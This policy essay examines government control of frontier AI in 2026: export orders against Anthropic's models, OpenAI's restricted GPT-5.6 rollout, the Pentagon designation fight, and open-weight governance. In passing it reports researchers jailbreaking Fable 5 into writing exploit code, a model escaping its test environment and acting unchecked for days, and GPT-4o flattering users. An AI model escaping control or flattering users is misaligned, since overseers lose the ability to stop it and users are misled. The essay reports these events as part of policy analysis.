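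In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI for safety. The wording of the question about rules and speed probably raised support for rules, because it named an attractive benefit and only a vague cost. Support might fall if the question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment or a Chinese lead in AI.

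In early 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. American law governs most of the leading closed models, so a system that satisfied American voters could still lack support among many of the people it affects.

None of these surveys included a question about who should control the most capable models, and all of them predate Mythos Preview and the escapes of July 2026. They can't establish whether METR is competent or which models are too dangerous to release. But they are evidence against any company's claim that the public has already chosen it as a steward.

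Even a highly trusted company could hold power that nobody could challenge, just as a tenant may like a landlord who can evict her without a reason. By Rost's standards, people need reasons they could accept and a practical way to contest a decision. A vote in a legislature comes closer to meeting those standards than a survey does, because the losing side can sue, campaign and try to repeal the law.

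## Handling government orders to a private developer

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's newest models offline without a vote by any legislature. The department sent the company a letter on a Friday afternoon, and by that night nobody could use the models. When only one company holds a model, anyone who can command that company can switch the model off or change what it does. The US government repeatedly used or tested this power in 2026, mostly to restrict models, but in one case to remove limits on its own use of them.

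### The objection to wider Mythos access

In April, Anthropic planned to offer Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. White House officials told the company they opposed the plan, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An administration official confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

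The security concern was reasonable, given the breach of Mythos Preview earlier that month. But this was an objection, not an order, and it seems to have had little lasting effect. The 2 June expansion of Project Glasswing added more than twice as many organisations as Anthropic had planned in April.

### The order of 12 June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees.

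Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The time to comply was about 90 minutes, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. A later deadline might not have helped much. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users don't state their nationality when they register, that they can easily disguise their location, and that an American could forward the answers to someone abroad.

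Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

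Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the exploit code. If so, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

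The administration blamed Anthropic, and a senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic may therefore have known that officials were worried, although it says the letter gave no specific details of their concern.

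| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress, two from each party, ask Lutnick to explain the order |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
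| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Anthropic ended the standoff partly by training a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may be good, but it is hard to call them voluntary because the government obtained them while keeping the company's newest products off the market.

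### Whether using a model is an export

US export law lets the Commerce Department inform a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, the department regularly does this with sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person.

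It's also doubtful whether using a model is an export. If a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a rota, she receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the computers that serve Anthropic's customers. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't clearly have that power now.

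The department could reply that a competitor can distil a model from its answers, so access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as a release.

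No court has ruled on the Commerce Department's legal theory. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, brought the June lawsuit but dropped it once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The department could therefore use it again, and a company would have to comply before contesting the order.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

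While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

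OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* quotes a memo in which Altman told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI sent names to the government and got feedback on them, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

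OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a temporary limit as the best route to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI had tested Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own, so OpenAI rated it below its "Critical" level for cyber risk.

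OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime". The voluntary route was easier on customers, because nobody lost a tool they already relied on, but it was also harder to challenge. A court can cancel an order, but a business that the government quietly left off OpenAI's list had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal.

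Screening customers also did not address dangers inside the company. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies Sol as the model that escaped from its test environment in July. To prevent the escape, officials would have needed to inspect OpenAI's test environment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on a model, while the Commerce Department wanted more. The Pentagon had used Claude under a special usage policy since March 2025, and that September it insisted on using it for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

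In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation was a much heavier penalty than cancelling a contract, because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

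Anthropic had to fight the two designations in different courts, with opposite results.

| | Defence procurement law | Federal supply-chain law (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
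| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in early December | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim and attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

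Under the broader law, the appeals court did not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court accepted two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Pentagon officials feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery. The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, a test that almost any AI supplier could fail.

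The Pentagon had also skipped the procedure the law requires before a designation. The court called this "harmless error" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as finding that the missing steps would not have changed the decision. This is a weak reason to excuse skipping them, because an official who has already decided can say the same about almost any hearing.

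On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 5 December.

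The Pentagon has a serious argument that it should decide, because voters elect the officials who command the armed forces and nobody elected Anthropic to rule out a lawful operation. But a company that will supply its model for any lawful purpose sets no limits of its own. Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that its mission constrains it, because it gave up government business and exposed itself to a severe penalty.

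Both sides feared depending on someone else's decision. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views. A month later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access for everyone else.

### Who should decide, and by what procedure

Some people saw the June order as the kind of check that critics of stewardship demand. A private company had built a model it described as dangerous, and officials who answer to an elected president stopped it from deciding alone who could use it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argues that if people could easily get around Fable's safeguards, the danger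 might be great enough to justify intervention in any other industry.

Others saw a government using enormous power without rules. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein finds no coherent legal framework for when the government should act or what standard it should apply. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" resting on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Some of Kahn's sources suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. The dispute with the Pentagon makes that suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it.

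Someone can want the government to have the final say and still object to how it used that power. Anthropic took that position on the day of the order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Representative Ted Lieu's record shows the same distinction between giving the government power over AI and letting officials use it without explanation. He and three other members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the legally required notice process for new controls, who had tested the models, whether unrestricted open-weight models had similar capabilities, and who would decide when access could return. A month later, Lieu introduced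 a bill to give the government an AI "kill switch".

| Action | Legal basis | Chance to respond beforehand | Reasons | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to wider Mythos access | None reported | Yes, because it was not an order | Reported through the press | None |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, used in a new way | Disputed; about 90 minutes once the letter arrived | In a private letter that the press published | A lawsuit that ended before any ruling |
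| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None needed for a voluntary limit | Yes, in private talks | Reported through the press | None |
| Pentagon designations | Two procurement laws | The Pentagon skipped required steps under at least one law | Argued in court | Two courts, with opposite results |

Unlike METR, the Commerce Department can stop a model, but it took this severe step before sharing its evidence or allowing a proper debate. The White House Accord later that year didn't solve this problem because it covers companies' internal controls and audits, not the government's own procedure.

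A fair procedure could still be fast. An official could order an immediate suspension, give the company the evidence within two days, and publish as much of the reasoning as security allowed within a week. The order could expire after 14 days unless an independent panel with technical expertise renewed it. The panel would have to assess marginal risk by comparing the model with others on the market. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had its hearing before the 18 days were over.

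### What the order meant for people outside the United States

The government meant to cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5, but American customers lost it too because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. When the Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June, it started with US organisations and their staff, including their foreign employees. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners in Glasswing. A power company in an allied country might therefore have had to wait behind American companies even if it had passed Anthropic's vetting.

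Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop Britain from using America's best models. The order also affected businesses that never log in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether their sales or coding software sent requests to the suspended models in the background, and whether foreign staff could reach the models through that software.

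No contract with Anthropic can fully protect a foreign customer from a government order, because Anthropic can't promise what its own government may forbid. Even under the energy-for-access deals that Leicht suggests, Anthropic could only lobby for its ally, and lobbying takes longer than 90 minutes.

The possibility of such government orders strengthens the case for open weights, because Washington cannot recall a copy that a hospital in Nairobi has already downloaded. Open models are only a few months behind closed ones, so the hospital might accept a weaker model for that security, or use a closed model every day and keep an open one as a backup.

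Open weights reduce this dependence but don't eliminate it. The largest open models need expensive chips, which the United States can stop companies from exporting. If the hospital rents computers from an American cloud company, an order to that company could cut the hospital off too. The developer may also stop publishing new versions, perhaps because its own government tells it to, and the hospital's copy would then fall behind newer models.

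### What happens to the safety brake

Open weights give a criminal the same protection they give the hospital. If researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 build complete attacks for anyone who asked, the government could have ordered Anthropic to switch it off within hours. If the weights had been published, no order could have disabled the copies that attackers already had.

After the July escape, Lieu argued for a kill switch, stressing that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). A government that knew about this could have ordered OpenAI to shut down the computers running the agents, but it could not do the same for agents running on thousands of private machines around the world.

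Government orders to a developer, like a company's power to ban users, lose most of their value as a check once people can download an equally capable model. According to Anthropic, downloadable models already matched Fable 5 with its safeguards on the tasks in Amazon's report, but they did not match Mythos 5.

A government can also weaken its power to shut down AI models by using that power badly. Every unexplained order gives foreign governments and businesses a reason to move to models that nobody can switch off, and some of them will fund better ones. Publishing reasons and allowing a quick appeal would therefore serve safety as well as fairness, because more users would stay with systems that someone can still stop. A country that fears American pressure may still want its own copy, even if American courts review every order.

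### How a steward can prepare for the next order

A company can't refuse a lawful order, but it can decide beforehand how to handle a request. It could require officials to put requests in writing, then publish each one after a fixed delay and say whether it complied. In a same-day statement in June, Anthropic told customers what had happened and what it disputed, four days before outsiders could read the letter. Without such statements, outsiders can't tell whether a company made a safety decision itself or the government made it.

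Technical preparation is harder. If Anthropic had been able to restrict access by nationality, it might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. But this would have required collecting identity documents from a huge number of people, and it would have made future orders against particular nationalities much easier to carry out. It might be better to have an agreement with an outside laboratory to test any claimed safety failure within two days, so that the company and the government have the same evidence while the order can still change.

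A steward should publish its limits on military use before it signs a contract, and tell its trustees and evaluators whenever a government asks for an exception. An overseer should compare the limits before and after each large government contract, and ask which requests the company has turned down.

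## Making open diffusion safe and answerable

An overseer can ask a company about its military contracts because the company still runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of other people can run the model, and most of them have made no promises to the public. Supporters of open diffusion therefore have to explain who will provide information about a published model, answer questions about it, and face consequences if it causes harm.

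### Who is responsible for a published model

A published model often passes through several hands before it reaches a user, and each party controls something different.

| Party | What it controls | A duty that could apply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything before release, and the next version | Test the model, publish the results, report serious incidents | It can't repair or recall existing copies |
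| Download site | Which models people can find there | Remove models built for abuse | People can copy them elsewhere |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Its own service | Filter requests and ban abusers | Attackers with their own hardware don't need it |
| Company that adapts the model | Its own version | Name the original model and test again after changes | It may hide the origin or lack the skill to test |
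| User | What they do with the answers | Obey criminal law and pay for damage | Someone has to find them first |

EU law already puts duties on some developers of open models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risks must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. However, developers can report only the incidents they hear about.

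Some developers try to bind users by contract. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains why this often fails. A developer may publish a policy that forbids certain uses but release the model under a licence that allows any use, which leaves little legal basis for enforcing the policy. Stricter licences can also fail. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses alleged military use of Meta's models that the licence terms failed to prevent.

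**Hosts.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which is a serious obstacle for casual abusers. But these sites have a lot of models to check. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* puts the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone at more than 113,000. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each Qwen derivative would need over nine years of full-time work.

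Companies that run open models for paying customers see the requests, so they can filter them and ban users just as a closed provider can. Most people can't run the largest models themselves, so these companies may be the most useful place to put a legal duty. A law could require them to keep safeguards switched on, check the identity of heavy users and report attempted attacks. Customers would lose some privacy and probably pay slightly more. Determined criminals could still rent computers and install the model themselves, or use a host in a country without such a law.

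In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A customer who doesn't know this can't check whether a flaw in DeepSeek V3 affects Rakuten's model. A rule requiring companies that adapt a model to name the original would take them almost no effort to follow.

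Under EU law, a company that modifies a model heavily enough becomes its "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. European Commission guidance suggests setting the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that, so someone could make it much more dangerous and stay below the threshold. These duties would be better based on what the change does, such as removing refusals or adding training in virology.

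**Users.** Criminal law already covers people who use a model to attack others. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The police have to identify the attackers and get them to court, and they may be in a country that won't extradite them. Victims could sue, but few hackers could pay for the damage from shutting down a hospital.

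Courts could make the developer pay instead, since it has more money. But if developers were liable for every misuse, few would publish anything. A fairer rule would hold each party liable for its own carelessness. The developer would pay if it skipped reasonable tests, the host if it ignored warnings about a customer, and the adapter if it removed safeguards without replacing them.

### Testing open and closed models before release

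A developer has the most control just before it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that every step before release matters more because nobody can reverse the release. US policy in 2026 did not focus on these earlier steps.

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of certain models, with access up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, White House officials told the leading American companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open-weight models were exempt too, as Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The programme covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art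 cyber abilities, though officials might add open models later if their abilities improved sharply.

The exemption has some practical logic. Moonshot has little reason to submit a model voluntarily to the US government, and testing only American open models would have put them at a disadvantage. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also wanted to support American open-source AI, and thought any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. But the programme leaves out open models, and a danger missed in an open model is permanent.

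Testing takes time and money, which could keep small developers out unless weaker models are exempt. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers in which test results determine how openly a developer may release its model, so a model too dangerous to publish might still go to vetted researchers rather than be banned. Its survey of current practice found no commonly adopted standard for deciding how openly to release a model. Tests also achieve little if nobody has to act on the results. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, whatever they found.

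### Publishing after a delay

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for long, but they can prepare while it is still scarce. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when the most advanced models gain an ability and ends when that ability is widely available. She notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

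A developer can lengthen the buffer by waiting to publish. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. This gave the organisations time to start repairs before the weights were public.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes making delayed releases routine in the United States. AI companies want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had approved each one. Businesses could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

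The length of the delay is hard to set. In early December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, so an American release would have to be less than three months old to beat it. A six-month delay would give defenders time to fix far more flaws, but by then many users would prefer the stronger Chinese model. The Manhattan Institute accepts that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

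Delaying a model's open release stops protecting people once another open model has the same ability. A delay of a fixed number of months makes little sense for biological risks, because vaccines and controls on synthetic DNA may take years. The developer could instead name the defences that must exist before it publishes the model, and let an outside body decide whether they do. The risk is that the conditions never seem to be met and the delay becomes permanent.

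### Strengthening society's defences

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting most of the effort into defences. They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and recommend resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. When a user asks a model for a persuasive email, the request looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can see who sent the email and how many copies went out.

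The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that if restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, the urgent task is to use those months to prepare. The proposals go beyond technical repairs and include protecting democratic institutions and building technical expertise, according to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

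Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls a related idea "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration. He wants society to speed up the development of technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. Air filters are a good example because they work against diseases that nobody has identified yet.

Suppose each person with a new disease infects 1.5 others, and half of those infections happen in offices and schools. If filters prevent 70% of infections there, each person infects 1.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.975 others, and the outbreak slowly shrinks. If each person would otherwise infect 3 others, the same filters reduce this to 1.95, and the outbreak keeps growing, though much more slowly.

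A school that buys air filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to people its pupils would have infected, so schools will buy too few unless governments help to pay. Software has a similar problem because volunteers maintain code that large companies use for free. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported in 2026 were still unfixed in November, so defences can lag far behind even when people know what to fix.

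Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view of AI as the median outcome and don't put probabilities on the alternatives. This is a weakness if a much worse outcome has even a few per cent chance, because policies that suit the median could fail badly in the worse case. They would reply that drastic restrictions are also dangerous, because such restrictions concentrate power and make society less resilient. The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone could build good enough defences against the worst attacks. The case for resilience is strong for ordinary fraud and most hacking, but its supporters still have to show that defences against an engineered epidemic would arrive in time.

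An overseer can at least measure progress. It could track the share of critical software flaws that maintainers fix before an open model can exploit them, and the share of synthetic DNA orders that sellers screen.

### A publicly funded research commons

Better defences need experts who can work with advanced models without working for the companies that own them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, calls for a "research commons" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. It would give scientists from many institutions access to computing power and the best models. He compares AI with the early internet, when telephone and computer companies had good reason to keep networks closed, but researchers built open protocols that let anyone connect without permission.

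The Berkeley computer scientists Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez develop a similar idea in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. They want permanent institutions that train researchers and give lawmakers neutral advice. These institutions would not have to publish every model. Trusted scientists might instead study a closed model's weights in a secure setting, under rules the developer could not change at will. Asawa and Gonzalez compare this with patents, which give inventors temporary protection in exchange for publishing how an invention works.

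Money is the main difficulty. At its rate for the first nine months, Anthropic was on course to spend roughly $25 billion on computing in 2026. A commons with $1 billion a year would have 4% of that. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push it towards ideas they overlook. A commons could probably do excellent work on safety tests and unusual designs, but it would be much less able to give the public an alternative to the best commercial models.

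Asawa and Gonzalez also acknowledge that OpenAI began with similar aims and then needed investors. To avoid this, they propose permanent support from governments, industry and charities. But a legislature can cut the budget, and companies that donate computing power may influence what the researchers study. The commons would need several funders, none large enough to close it by withdrawing. If it built a frontier model, it would have to decide whether to publish the weights, and would face the same risks as any other developer.

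### What to do about Chinese models

Many of the strongest open models come from companies that American law can't easily reach. Congress has been considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to Rep. Gabe Evans's office, the Commerce Department would have to look for barriers to using American open models and help remove them (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would also publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries, covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons.

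These assessments could help a hospital choose between models, but the bill would mostly supply information. Its safety assessments also concentrate on foreign models, although a criminal could use a dangerous American open model just as easily.

Hedlin (2026) goes further in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. He wants the US government to promise to pay developers only when they deliver an open model that meets set standards for performance and safety. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. American developers could also share methods for making open models safer with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This would make more models safer without requiring any developer to obey American law, but attackers could still choose less safe ones.

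**Chip controls.** The United States has more influence over hardware. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese firms more than a set amount of remote computing power (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

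A cluster of 750 such chips, each running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a common benchmark for a very large training run. But 64 chips are enough to run Kimi K3, so 750 could run 11 copies at once. Chip controls can therefore slow the training of future models but do very little about models people have already downloaded. Smuggling also weakens the controls. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips.

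The controls may also encourage the openness that worries some of their supporters. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups don't have enough chips to serve many customers while training new models. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the models, and also attracts investors and staff.

Webster argued in August that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights but had not settled how to balance openness with control. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were more likely to prompt one.

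In October China proposed export controls that would cover the weights of some of its best models. The Commerce Ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The thresholds include two trillion weights and ranking among the world's top ten models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) also reports a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports might get automatic licences, so the draft could restrict open releases tightly or hardly at all.

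Foreigners could still use the restricted models through apps and websites. If China enforced the rule strictly, its companies would keep their best weights private and sell access, much as American stewards do. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so yet.

Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before release. A safety specialist they quote considers this a good compromise but warns that no method removes the risk completely.

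Some rules can work without China's cooperation. A British law for companies that run models for customers would apply equally whether they ran Kimi K3 or an American model. So would a requirement that anyone who adapts a model name the original. Such rules protect people from careless businesses more than from foreign attackers. No American rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons, so preventing that would take an agreement with Beijing. The White House Accord doesn't help, because all six signatories are American companies (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if the United States had strong open models of its own, because both countries would then accept comparable limits.

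US senators warned in August that suddenly cutting off access to American models could also drive businesses and governments to Chinese ones (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

### Whether open weights really spread power

David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker dispute the idea that publishing a model takes power away from large companies. They accept that open models are easier to study and adapt, but a few companies still own most of the computing power, the largest datasets and the tools that developers build with. Openness can even strengthen those companies. When Meta publishes a model, outsiders improve it for free and learn to work with Meta's technology, and many of them rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run it.

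Truthout applies this objection to the July letter supporting open weights, which those three cloud companies and Nvidia signed. It adds that publishing a model gives no say to the people, many in poorer countries, who label its data and review its answers. Publishing a model also doesn't stop a government from using it to monitor its citizens.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, shares many of these concerns but thinks the critics underestimate what other companies can learn. Even a partly open model lets them cut costs and build skills, and some may eventually compete with the original developer. He expects openness to last because leading companies use it to compete with each other. A company that is behind can give away a model to win users from a rival that charges. But Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its latest flagship model suggests that a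 company may stop releasing weights once openness no longer suits its strategy or its government.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Suppose a translation agency uses an open model that five companies run for customers. If one company doubles its price, the agency can move to another, or buy a few chips and run the model itself if it is small enough. With a closed model, it would have to accept the price or change models. Open weights make it much harder for a single company to cut the agency off. But the agency still can't decide what the next model will do or who will own the data centres that train it. Widder and colleagues are right that giving people a say in those decisions takes more than published weights. Competition law, public computing power and stronger rights for workers could all help, and none requires a country to give up open models.

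### Who can detect, correct and reverse a mistake

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after people found that it flattered users excessively. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. People download it more than three million times a month.

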